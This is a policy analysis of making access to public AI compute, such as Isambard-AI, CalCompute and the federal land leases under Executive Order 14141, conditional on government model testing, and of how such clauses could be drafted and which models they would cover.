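# Making access to public compute conditional on government safety testing

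## What the bargain is and who takes part in it

Governments help some AI developers get computing power. They run supercomputers on which companies and universities can apply for time, pay part of the cost of renting machines, and offer land and permits to firms that build data centres. A testing condition requires developers who accept this help to let a government institute examine the resulting AI models for serious risks, usually before release. The developer gets computing power that it could not otherwise afford, or could not get as soon, in exchange for giving the government the right to examine a model that it would otherwise have to ask to see.

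For example, a British start-up that wants to train a language model might apply for several months on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol. The government accepts the application and sends terms of access, which require the company to submit the finished model for testing. The company signs, trains the model and notifies the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) when a version is close to release. It then gives the institute access, which may be a private connection for questioning the model with its safety filters off, or a copy of the model's parameters (the numbers produced by training). Institute staff spend some weeks measuring what the model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit security holes in software, and how easily a user can get it to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They send the results to the company and to ministers,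 and the company releases the model, with or without changes.

UK AISI already tests leading models before release by arrangement with their makers, and start-ups already get time on the public machines, but the two are not linked. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) sets out five principles for allocating that time, including national priorities, large bets and speed. None concerns the safety of the resulting models.

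### Compute and why developers want more of it

"Compute" means computing power, including the chips that carry out AI calculations and the software and buildings that support them. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters as it processes a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) identified compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI. They explained that developers seek more compute because models trained with more of it become more capable, fairly predictably. When they wrote, the training compute of notable models was doubling about every six months. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield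 (2024) gave the training compute of two OpenAI models as 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. He thought another ten-thousandfold rise was possible by 2030, in a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts.

Public machines are small compared with what the largest training runs need. The UK's AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, had a peak speed in 2025 of 21 "AI exaFLOPS", or 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and the UK government plans to raise that to 420 by 2030. A training run the size of GPT-4's would occupy the whole 2025 resource for about eleven days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report their training, would take nearly eight weeks. The run that Belfield imagined for 2030 would occupy the enlarged resource for fifteen years. Actual runs would take longer, because training reaches only part of a machine's peak speed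 and no ordinary user gets the whole machine.

Time on a public machine is worth a lot to a start-up or a university laboratory but little to a frontier company, meaning one whose general-purpose models are among the most capable of their time. Models trained on public machines may still be harmful. As Sastry and colleagues pointed out, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls as algorithms and chips improve, so a run that fits on a public machine should yield a more capable model each year.

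Compute also suits a bargain because a supplier can withhold it. Anyone can copy an algorithm, a dataset or a trained model, but chips are physical objects, and their owner can shut a user out, measure what the user consumes and notice when a very large job is running. Sastry and colleagues based their case for governing AI through compute partly on these properties. A government needs no reporting law to monitor use of its own supercomputer, because the operator's records already show who used how many chips and for how long.

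### Three kinds of state help

Public compute is usually defined broadly. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, applied the term to any programme that uses government funds to give particular groups access to compute. It sorted these programmes by design, from general-purpose supercomputers to networks of small local centres. For a testing condition, who runs the machine and who signs a contract with the developer matter more than design, and on that basis state help comes in three kinds.

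The most direct form of access is an allocation on a public machine. The UK's AI Research Resource began with Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine at Cambridge. Universities have been its heaviest users. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reported 414 projects from 43 universities. Start-ups get access through Sovereign AI, a government-backed fund that invests in young companies and gives them computing time, and their demand has begun to strain capacity. The US counterpart is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot in which federal bodies and technology companies supply computing resources to researchers. In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the EU runs with 32 countries and three private partners, gives research projects free access and start-ups special terms. In all of these programmes a public body, or a host acting for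 it, sets the terms of access, so a testing clause could be added to those terms. Most users, though, will never produce a model that needs testing for serious risks.

Under subsidies and credits, the hardware stays privately owned. Some Chinese cities issue vouchers that cut the price of compute for AI start-ups by 40 to 50 per cent, according to Davies and Vipra, and India pays part of the cost of chips or cloud time while monitoring for misuse and resale. Credits are quick to administer because they need no new institution. Sastry and colleagues warned that credits can also strengthen the largest cloud companies, and Davies and Vipra added that they give public bodies less control over the infrastructure and how it is used. A government can still attach conditions to a voucher, but to find out what the recipient trained, it must ask the recipient or a commercial cloud provider.

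Land and permits for private data centres are not strictly public compute, since the government does not own the machines, pay for them or decide who uses them, but they give it more leverage than public compute does. The UK government expects public infrastructure to provide only a small share of national capacity, and it is backing "AI Growth Zones", sites for private data centres that should each be able to serve at least 500 megawatts of demand by 2030. In the United States, Executive Order 14141 of January 2025 attached a testing clause to leases of federal land, but the order was revoked six months later. Offering land and permits can reach developers who would never apply to use a university supercomputer. However, this support is only loosely tied to any particular model, because the firm that builds on the land may rent its machines to many developers over many years, and someone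 has to pass the testing duty down to each of them.

### The testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research organisation inside the British government. It says its purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its staff study how far models can help with cyber attacks and how well safeguards hold up against misuse. They also study whether a model behaves as its makers intended, whether it could copy itself or evade control, and how strongly it can sway people's views. The institute has priority access to the AI Research Resource, so the imagined start-up and its tester would both be using it.

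The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Commerce Department, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It has since been renamed again. Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing about it predates the change and uses CAISI. American testing efforts have recently focused on hacking. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models, which Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described as voluntary. A month later the White House had still not published it, according to CBS News, in *White House framework for testing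 AI models remains hidden*.

Neither institute is a regulator. The page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised 2026) lists NIST's work on AI as research, testing, guidelines and standards, but not enforcement. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that UK AISI "is not a regulator" and that its work so far has depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee added that such cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) likewise judged the institute's access to be under threat, because it relies on companies' goodwill and has no legal power to compel them.

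### The case for a condition

One argument for a testing condition is that publicly funded compute needs oversight. Sastry and colleagues welcomed efforts to give academics and nonprofits more compute, and in a footnote they expected the overwhelming majority of these users to do useful work with it. But they added that subsidised compute must still be subject to oversight, because experience in other fields shows that poorly supervised research funding can pay for unjustifiably risky or unethical projects. This principle is hard to dispute, but it does not require model testing, which the footnote does not mention. A government could satisfy it by screening applicants or reviewing research plans. The paper's guardrails also call for leaving small-scale computing alone and using compute-based controls only where a risk justifies acting in advance, which would exempt most of the projects on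 a machine like Isambard-AI.

Davies and Vipra came closer. After interviewing more than twenty policymakers and experts, they recommended, among other things, that governments "explore conditionality" for users of public compute. Their main worry was value capture, the risk that private companies take public resources and keep all the gains. So the conditions they put first are that users might have to publish their findings and share their trained models, while remaining free to build commercial products later. Safety testing comes next, as something that access terms "could" also include, with help from regulators and standards bodies. They suggested the NAIRR pilot's open-science principles as a starting framework. They acknowledged that the mechanisms for imposing conditions are underdeveloped, that research funders, universities and regulators control many of them, and that heavy requirements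 could drive away valuable research. They support the idea of a testing condition but leave nearly all of its design to others.

The other argument is that a contract can require testing where the law does not. Britain has no legislation on the safety of frontier AI, and UK AISI cannot require a developer to submit a model. A contract needs no new statute, only a government with something to offer and a developer who wants it enough to accept the terms. This could make a testing condition a useful stopgap in Britain, where the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, has promised to legislate "wherever necessary" without saying when. The argument is weaker in the European Union, which already has an AI Act. In either place, a contract binds only those who sign it, and the developers whose models most worry governments tend to own their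 machines or have partnerships with the big cloud companies, so public compute has the least to offer them.

Belfield, also a lead author on the paper by Sastry and colleagues, proposed getting round that limit by allowing only developers who submit to oversight to gather the advanced chips needed for a frontier training run. Regulators might in time use independent tests to decide whether to authorise release. His scheme extends to a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which would carry out frontier training at jointly run, heavily secured facilities. The partners would start with a pilot project, invest more as they learned from it, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield argued that the partnership could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects led by large technology companies or single states.

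This is a much bigger undertaking than a clause in an access agreement. Controlling who may accumulate chips takes legal power over private purchases, which a contract was supposed to make unnecessary. The partnership would also make governments both sponsors of the model and judges of its safety. Belfield acknowledged that his scenarios lose much of their point if progress stops depending on ever larger training runs. The same is true of an access agreement, since a condition on compute has force only while developers need the compute.

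### What any version has to settle

The imagined start-up agreed to its terms easily because the example left out difficult details, such as which models the terms cover. Suppose it trains its first model on Isambard-AI and its second, more capable one on rented machines abroad. A model-level condition would not cover the second model, because it applies only to models made with the public compute. A developer-level condition would, because it applies to all of a recipient's models above some threshold, wherever the recipient trained them, but this is a much larger commitment to require in return for a few months of computing time.

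The bargain could take different forms depending on what follows a bad test result. Under information-only testing, the institute reports its findings to the company and the government, and the company decides what to do. Under a release veto, the government could forbid or delay release, and the institute, which is not a regulator, would take on something close to a regulator's job. The tester's independence matters more as its power grows. In Britain, the government that runs the institute may also be investing in the start-up through Sovereign AI. In Washington, CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026).

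Voluntary cooperation often takes the form of a memorandum of understanding, which states what the parties intend and is usually not enforceable in court. A contract can be easier to enforce, but by the time a model is ready for testing, the developer has already used the compute. The government then has little leverage unless the developer still has time left on the machine, hopes for another allocation or faces some other penalty.

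The order of testing and release matters even more if the start-up plans an open-weight release, because anyone can download the trained parameters and nobody can take them back. A test after release can only describe the risk. The conditions that Davies and Vipra suggested could therefore conflict, since a duty to share trained models pushes the developer towards this irreversible kind of release. Whoever drafts the terms would have to say which duty comes first, how many weeks the institute may take, and what happens if it has no staff free when the model arrives. Each added term makes the public compute less attractive, and a developer with another supplier can turn it down. A developer with no other supplier may accept the terms for a training run that continues after the ministers who set them have left office.

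## The testing clause in the US infrastructure order of January 2025

Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025 in his last week in office, offered companies federal land for data centres big enough to train frontier models. Even the largest AI companies might want this land, but a company that took it would have to accept lease terms, including one on government evaluation of models. President Trump revoked the order that July. Its wording is still a useful draft of a testing condition, because its drafters had to settle in legal language who would sign, which models would count and what signing would commit the company to.

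### What the government offered

The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), required the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three suitable sites on their own land by the end of February 2025. They would invite proposals by the end of March and name the winners by the end of June. The leases would set targets of starting construction by 1 January 2026 and running at full capacity by the end of 2027. Each site was for a "frontier AI data center", meaning one that could, within a reasonable time, produce a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art in either performance or training compute. The definition set no fixed number of operations, so the threshold would have changed as the state of the art advanced.

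The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described gigawatt-scale data centres that companies would build, own and operate "all at private expense". Companies would pay for the land at market value, the agencies' environmental reviews, any new transmission lines and the eventual decommissioning of the site.

Companies stood to gain mainly time. Agencies had to prioritize these sites, aim to issue every permit needed for construction by the end of 2025, and assign staff to the environmental reviews. The Energy Department would help find spare capacity on the electricity grid. In a note for prospective bidders, *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn wrote that such projects often take years to permit, and that the order did not speed up the many non-federal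 permits that new transmission lines would probably need. A company that already had a private site and a power connection might therefore have gained little from a federal lease, and the testing clause could apply only to companies that wanted a lease.

An applicant's willingness to submit models for testing was not among the sixteen listed criteria for choosing the winners, although a catch-all item would have let the departments consider it. The criteria included financing, the skill of the applicant's engineers, labour standards, and safety and security measures at the site. The departments also had to consider the applicant's plans for commercialising or deploying what it developed at the site, including model weights (a model's trained parameters).

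### The lease terms

Section 4(h) of the order listed ten terms for the departments to write into the leases. Seven had little to do with what anyone's models could do. Companies had to:

- aim for the construction and operating dates (item i);
- match their electricity use, hour by hour, with new clean power (ii);
- bear all the costs (iii);
- report their investors, and limit the involvement of anyone the departments objected to on security grounds (vi);
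- plan to offer spare computing power to start-ups and small firms (viii);
- explore further sources of clean energy (ix);
- buy a share of American-made advanced chips, or plan how to start using them (x).

Item (v), the testing clause, required companies owning or operating a frontier data centre to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department, represented by the head of the US AI Safety Institute. The memorandum would cover any model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site" and any model that a company handled while doing work there. Its purpose was "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" so that the institute could assess the models' national-security and other significant risks.

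The clause was broad. A company might train a model at a private data centre in Texas and use the federal site only to answer customers' queries, and the memorandum would still cover the model because it runs there. It would not cover the company's next model if the company kept it off the site. The clause set no minimum size or ability, so it covered a small translation model stored at the site as well as a frontier model. The institute would have had to decide for itself which models were worth testing.

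Item (iv) required companies to guard against theft and sabotage by following technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. The standards had to protect model weights as well as buildings and equipment. The Commerce Department would choose the standards, working through NIST and its AI Safety Institute. Protecting the weights matters for testing because a thief who copies them can run the model without the safeguards that the company places around it. The item also directed the institute to evaluate the security implications of publicly available models that it considered globally significant, a task that did not depend on any company signing an agreement.

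Under item (vii), companies had to take "appropriate steps" to help the government use AI for national security, military preparedness and intelligence, including collaborating on "regularly recurring assessments" of the national-security implications of models developed on federal sites. Companies also had to commit to giving the government access to those models for national-security work, on terms no worse than market rates. This access commitment makes the government a customer, but does not let an institute test a model for dangers before anyone else uses it.

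Item (vii) also complicates the purpose of the testing. The White House expected the evaluations to assess both a model's risks and its potential to advance national-security objectives. A model skilled at finding security holes in software would be both a hazard and an asset in the same report. The order did not settle which officials would read that report, a question a developer could reasonably ask.

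### What the clause leaves out

A company might have finished training a model on leased land in early 2028 and planned to release it a month later, having signed its memorandum years before. Item (v) did not oblige the company to notify the institute that the model existed, hand the model over by a given date or wait for the results. The memorandum would have determined how much access the testers got. Even if they found that the model could help someone build a weapon, the order set no threshold that would make this a failure and gave no official the power to stop the release. The company and the institute would also have had to agree on whether anyone could publish the findings. The order therefore provided for information-only testing, and even the delivery of the information depended on a memorandum that the two sides had not yet written when the order was issued.

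Methods for testing dangerous capabilities were changing fast, so a pass mark fixed in January 2025 could have been useless by the time a site opened at the end of 2027. A memorandum can be revised as the tests change. These are reasons to draft loosely, but they do not explain the missing deadline, because a requirement to give the institute access before release would not have gone out of date however the tests changed.

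The lack of a penalty looks deliberate, or at least the drafters knew how to require one. The next subsection, 4(i), directed the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations within a year that would protect computing hardware on Defense Department sites and "provide for appropriate penalties". The Energy Department had to impose substantively the same requirements on its own sites as far as the law allowed. By contrast, a company that kept its models from the testers would have faced only whatever consequences the lease and the memorandum provided.

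The order was also vague on who would pay for the testing. Item (iii) made companies responsible for any costs that parties to the leasing framework incurred from work under it. Its examples included environmental reviews and transmission lines, but not model evaluation. An agency might have argued that the general wording covered evaluation, and a company would probably have disagreed.

### Whether a tenant would have had to cooperate

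The clause works best when one company holds the lease, owns the data centre and trains its own models there. Large data centres often have a more complicated structure. Section 4(h) allowed winning applicants to use contractors and subcontractors, and allowed one company to own the infrastructure while another operated it.

The duty in item (v) fell on "non-Federal parties", which the order defined as private-sector entities that contract with the Defense or Energy Department through its selection process. A property company might sign the lease and own the data centre, while a cloud company runs the machines under a subcontract and an AI developer rents them to train a model. The property company meets the definition and must sign the memorandum. The cloud company operates the data centre but appears not to have the duty, because it has no contract with either department. The developer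 neither owns nor operates the data centre and has no contract with the government.

The memorandum still covers the developer's model, because the developer trained it at the site. But the only signatory is the property company, which may have no copy of the model, no right to inspect it and no say over its release. The company could help the institute only by persuading the developer, its tenant's tenant, to cooperate.

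Other items show that the drafters considered renters. Item (vi) required companies to report on investment from people involved in the "development, operation, or use" of AI models running on the infrastructure, which could include a renter's backers. Item (viii) required companies to plan how to offer spare capacity to start-ups on non-discriminatory terms and with few barriers to entry. A start-up that did not want its model tested might have cited item (viii) and argued that a testing requirement was a barrier. The departments could have avoided these problems by requiring each leaseholder to write testing into its contracts with customers, and to make those customers do the same with theirs. They were free to do so when they drew up the leases, but item (v) did not require it.

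### What the lease could have enforced

A lease is enforceable in court, unlike most memorandums. Item (v) made signing the memorandum a term of the lease, so the department could treat a refusal to sign as a breach. It would have a much weaker case if the company signed and then ignored the institute's emails. The company would have met the terms of the lease, and its later conduct would fall under a document with little legal force. The department could have avoided this by drafting the lease to require the company to carry out the memorandum as well as sign it.

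Item (vii) is stronger on this point, though it gets less notice as a testing provision. It called for "collaborating" on recurring assessments, so a lease that followed its wording would have covered the company's conduct after signing. However, the duty applied only "as appropriate", and only to models developed on federal sites. The memorandum would have covered a model that the company trained elsewhere and only ran on the site, but these assessments would not.

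Even a well-drafted lease might have given the government a remedy too drastic to use. Ending a working data centre's lease over a late evaluation would leave a very expensive building idle and probably cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, so a company could guess that no department would do this. Smaller sanctions, such as a fee for each week of delay, would have been more credible, but the order left them to whoever wrote the leases.

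The departments might also have left the clause out. The opening words of section 4(h) required them to impose the ten terms only "to the extent consistent with their respective authorities" and with national defence, national security or the public interest. A department's lawyers could have concluded that a power to lease land did not cover conditions on software. A Secretary could have decided that testing would delay a project the military needed. Nobody outside government could have used the order to challenge such a decision, because its final section created no right enforceable against the United States. The same section made all the work subject to available funds, so the testing also depended on the institute's budget.

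### Terms of access in Britain

A government that allocates time on its own computers could write a firmer testing clause than the one in the order, because it can deal directly with the people training the model. Neither the published rules for Britain's AI Research Resource nor the law setting up California's planned public cloud contains such a clause. The NAIRR pilot, EuroHPC, the Chinese cities that issue compute vouchers, and the national programmes in South Korea, Japan, India and Canada all set their own terms, which may differ.

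Users of Isambard-AI accept a contract, the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, but do not agree in it to submit a model to anyone for testing. The part headed "Artificial Intelligence and National Security" would be the natural place for such a condition. It covers export controls, research security, limits on classified work and a promise to run AI in line with government guidance and the law. Elsewhere, users agree to comply with the EU's AI Act where it is relevant.

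The terms do contain some of the provisions that a testing condition would need. They define a user's "Material" to include results that the user computes on the system, which would include a trained model. Users must reasonably cooperate when the university has to supply information about that material to a government authority or to the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). The university can suspend a user who seems to be breaking the terms and can close accounts after a serious breach. It can also change the terms by posting a new version online, with advance notice of important changes, and users accept the new terms by continuing to use the system. Bristol could therefore add a testing clause for existing users without negotiating with each one. For now, users have to supply only information about a model, which is much less than access to it.

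This is a little surprising given what the machine is for. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI Project Description* includes support for research that "informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an extract from the university's grant terms, lists AI safety research among the machine's purposes. It also names the Frontier Model Taskforce, which became UK AISI, among the public bodies whose research the machine should support. So the institute uses Isambard-AI as one of its researchers. The UK government's compute roadmap also guarantees the institute capacity for its own work, but that guarantee gives it no role in checking what other people train on the same machine.

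Bristol's standard terms bar commercial use, so they suit university laboratories better than start-ups. Companies can get access through several other routes, each with its own published guidance. In 2026 these included the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), the start-up scheme in Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, the Rapid Access route in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, and the UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026). None of the guidance includes government testing of the resulting models. The table shows how much compute each route offered and which of its requirements came closest to addressing safety. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the type of chip used for most AI training.

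| Route | Compute per project | Nearest requirement to safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours | Ethical or responsible-research considerations, one of four criteria |
| Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million GPU hours | Due diligence and compliance with the law, including copyright law |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU hours | Whether anyone has raised concerns about the project's compliance information |
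| Cloud access call | Up to £400,000 of cloud credits | Ability to deliver the project safely, and adherence to the system's operating procedures |

The larger awards are big enough for the question to matter. According to UKRI, Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, so 1.4 million GPU hours would occupy the whole machine for almost eleven days. At peak speed, that would be roughly enough for a training run the size of GPT-4's. A Rapid Access award is one-seventieth the size, and testing everything produced with those awards would waste the institute's time.

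A testing condition would also have to fit into the Rapid Access process, in which officials give each application a light-touch review and aim to provide access within two weeks. Testing happens after training, so it need not delay access, but someone would have to judge at the outset whether a project might produce a model worth testing. Successful applicants to both Rapid Access and the open access call receive their award terms in an offer letter. The letter could in principle include a testing duty, though the published guidance does not mention one.

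The British government is willing to attach other lasting conditions to compute. In April 2026 it announced the first six start-ups to receive time on the AI Research Resource through Sovereign AI, among them Cosine, which develops coding models for defence and national security. According to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, Sovereign AI agreed a right of first refusal with several of them, giving the fund a prior claim to take part in future investment. The stated reason was that the public should capture some of the value from national resources. This condition covers the company's future as well as its work on the machine, so it is a larger commitment than a test of one model would be. This is evidence that officials can negotiate such terms with start-ups when they want something in return, which in this case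 was a financial stake.

They also have many applicants to choose from. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU hours, enough to occupy all of Isambard-AI for about seventeen months. Some applicants were building frontier models.

### CalCompute

California is at an earlier stage, so a testing condition is easier to add there. The state's frontier AI law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), set up a consortium to design a public cloud computing cluster called CalCompute, within the University of California if possible. The consortium must send its framework to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. On 1 December 2026, the consortium was still preparing a statewide assessment of computing resources and workforce needs, according to StateScoop's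 *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026).

The law requires the framework to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but at a minimum it must foster research that benefits the public and widen access to computing. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, CalCompute's purpose is to support "AI research and safety testing". That most naturally means that researchers would use the cluster to run tests, not that users would have to submit to tests to get access. In its summary of the law, the California Governor's Office (2025) listed CalCompute under innovation and incident reporting under safety.

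The same law places safety duties on developers regardless of who supplied the compute. The duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they do not have to let a government body test the model. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

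Few users of a university-based public cloud are likely to be that large. The California Legislature found that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that further legislation might then be needed. A testing condition on CalCompute could reach some of those companies sooner, without imposing a new duty on every small developer in the state.

The obvious place for a testing requirement is the consortium's framework, which must recommend rules for using the cluster, including how to decide which users and projects to support. The consortium's fourteen members come from research institutions, labour organisations, public-interest groups and the technical community, and the law gives no seat to a government testing institute. The consortium dissolves once it has submitted its report, so if the report does not recommend testing, it will be up to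 the Legislature or whoever runs the cluster to add it.

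## Which models are covered: those trained on public compute or all of a developer's

Whoever drafts a testing term for CalCompute or Isambard-AI has to choose between a model-level condition, limited to models that a developer makes with the public compute, and a developer-level one, which also reaches models that the developer trains elsewhere. (Executive Order 14141 used a third approach, covering any model that passed through the leased site.)

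A model-level clause might read:

> Before releasing any model that it trained wholly or partly with the Allocated Compute, the Recipient shall give the Institute access to that model for testing.

A developer-level clause might read:

> From the start of the allocation until two years after it ends, the Recipient and every company it controls shall give the Institute access for testing, before release, to any of their models that meets the Threshold, whatever computers they used to train it.

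The developer-level clause is longer because it needs an end date, a list of related companies and a threshold. Without the end date, a few months on a university supercomputer would bind a company forever. The hardest part of the model-level clause is deciding what counts as "partly" trained on public compute.

### What counts as trained on public compute

A drafter could define "partly" with a share rule, which covers a model if public compute supplied more than a set fraction of its training compute. Or the drafter could use a lineage rule, which covers a model if it descends from something the developer made on the public machine, however little compute that took.

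The European Union has had to settle similar questions. Its AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, so regulators need to know when a modified model counts as a new one and how to add up the compute used to develop it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer both questions in detail. They do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, revised 2026). However, the Commission was deciding who is responsible for a model, not what a developer owes in return for public help, and some of its answers would work badly in a testing condition.

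Developers usually pretrain a model on a very large body of data and then fine-tune it, which means training it further to specialise or improve it. A start-up might pretrain on rented machines and fine-tune on Isambard-AI. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning falls below that threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, so a testing condition with the same threshold would exempt most fine-tuning on public machines.

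That would be a serious gap, because fine-tuning can add a lot of ability with little compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI trained it to do this largely through reinforcement learning after pretraining, and industry observers put this later stage at 10 to 20 per cent of a model's total training compute. A start-up could do all of this later training on a public machine and stay under a one-third threshold. It could also reduce the public share of total compute by starting from a larger base model.

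A share rule also depends on a number that only the developer knows. The operator can log the compute used on its own chips, but not what the developer used elsewhere. The Commission accepts compute estimates within 30 per cent. Suppose a company used 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for private pretraining and 2 × 10²⁴ for public fine-tuning. The public compute is 36 per cent of the private compute, so the rule covers the model. If the company reports its private compute as 7 × 10²⁴, which is within the permitted error, the figure drops to 29 per cent and the model is exempt. A developer would therefore gain by reporting a high figure for its own training, whereas the AI Act rewards a low one.

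A lineage rule would cover the start-up's model, but it would also cover a downloaded model that a student spent an afternoon adapting. The drafter could fix this by setting a minimum number of GPU hours on the public machine, which the operator can check in its own records.

A developer might use Isambard-AI for hundreds of small training runs to find the best mix of data, then use that mix to train a large model on private machines. The large model would contain no parameters from the public machine. The Commission does not count compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", so the public share of the large model's compute would be zero. A lineage rule could in principle cover any model designed with results from the public machine, but nobody could enforce it, because researchers publish their lessons and take them to their next jobs.

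Ball and Ramakrishnan described a harder case, in which a developer uses one AI model to discover a better design for the next, and that model to discover another. They asked whether every later model should count as a descendant of the first, and how to weigh the human contribution. A developer could unintentionally avoid a model-level condition this way, since it makes sense to experiment on a small allocation of public compute and do the large training run elsewhere.

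**Synthetic data.** The developer can also use the public machine to run a model that writes training material, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, and then train another model on that material privately. The Commission counts the compute used to generate such data, including any samples the developer discards. But it leaves out publicly accessible synthetic data, because this may be indistinguishable from other public data. In a testing condition, this exception would let a developer avoid counting the public compute by posting the dataset online. The duty to publish that Davies and Vipra suggested for users of public compute could have the same effect. A lineage rule could instead cover any model that the recipient trains on data generated with its allocation, whether or not the data is published. The rule could not cover others who download the dataset, because they have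 not signed an agreement.

The Commission defines a model as starting with its large pretraining run and including anything the same provider later does to it. A testing condition that adopted this definition would cover an improved version released six months later without any extra wording. The developer could avoid the condition by starting a new pretraining run on private machines.

The same definition can cover more than the drafter intends. If a company pretrains its main model privately and uses the public machine to make one specialised variant, both are parts of the same model under the Commission's definition, and the sample clause would arguably cover both. For a start-up with only one base model, this would almost be a developer-level condition. The drafter should therefore specify whether the clause covers only the branch that used public compute.

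**Merging and distillation.** Developers can merge models by averaging their parameters. The Commission adds up the compute used to train all of them, so under a share rule a developer could lower the public share by merging in a large private model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", and the Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. A company could train a teacher on the public machine, distil it on private machines and release only the student. The sample clause would not require a test of the teacher, because the company never releases it, and the student would have little or no public compute to declare.

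The European Commission's guidelines don't clearly settle whether a smaller variant of a general-purpose model is itself general-purpose. Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), took the view that it is. The Commission's broad definition of a model somewhat supports that view, but its list of excluded compute weighs against it. A testing clause could avoid the dispute by covering any model that the recipient trains substantially on a covered model's outputs. Its drafters would also have to decide whether to cover models trained on the outputs of that second model.

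### Covering the whole developer

A lineage rule with a minimum number of hours handles most of these cases, though not the experiments. A developer-level condition handles all of them, because the institute doesn't need to know where the developer trained a model or what went into it. It also follows the risk more closely. If a start-up trains its most capable model on rented machines abroad, the institute would learn little about the harm the start-up's products could do by testing a weaker model trained on Isambard-AI.

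Ball and Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for regulating developers instead of models, though they were writing about legislation, not contracts. They argued that frontier companies change more slowly than their models, so rules that apply to companies need less updating. They also pointed to risks that arise from using models together. For example, a company might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent without dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. A model-level condition that covered only the weaker model would miss the combined risk, and a developer-level condition might also miss it if the institute tested each model separately.

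Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger is annual spending of more than $1 billion on AI research and development, a figure they set high partly to spare start-ups. That threshold would exempt nearly everyone who applies for time on a public machine. Their argument therefore gives much stronger support to a developer-level condition on a large company that leases federal land than to one on a start-up using the machine at Bristol. A contract doesn't need a spending trigger to identify the developer, because the developer has signed it, but the burden on small firms that worried them remains.

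The main objection to covering all of a developer's models is that a small grant would subject everything the recipient makes to testing. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) puts the machine's total cost at over £300 million for an expected five to six years of service. Spread over every chip and every hour, that is a little over £1 per GPU hour. A Rapid Access award of 20,000 GPU hours therefore costs the public about £23,000, and the largest open access award, at 1.4 million hours, costs about £1.6 million. Renting the same hours commercially would probably cost more, but the sums are still small. A start-up might reasonably object to having every product tested for two years in return for £23,000 of computing. A company that spends $1 billion a year would not open its whole range to government testers for £1.6 million, so the condition would drive away the developers whose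 models most need testing.

The developer can also be hard to identify. When a chemistry professor wins an allocation, the university may be the legal recipient, and a developer-level clause would then also cover models built by the university's linguists. Universities would need a narrower definition, such as the research group. For companies, the sample clause can be too narrow, because it covers firms that the recipient controls but not a firm that later buys the recipient. A large company could buy a start-up that had received an allocation, take over its staff and build the next model under the large company's name. The drafter could extend the clause to future owners, but that would make the start-up harder to sell.

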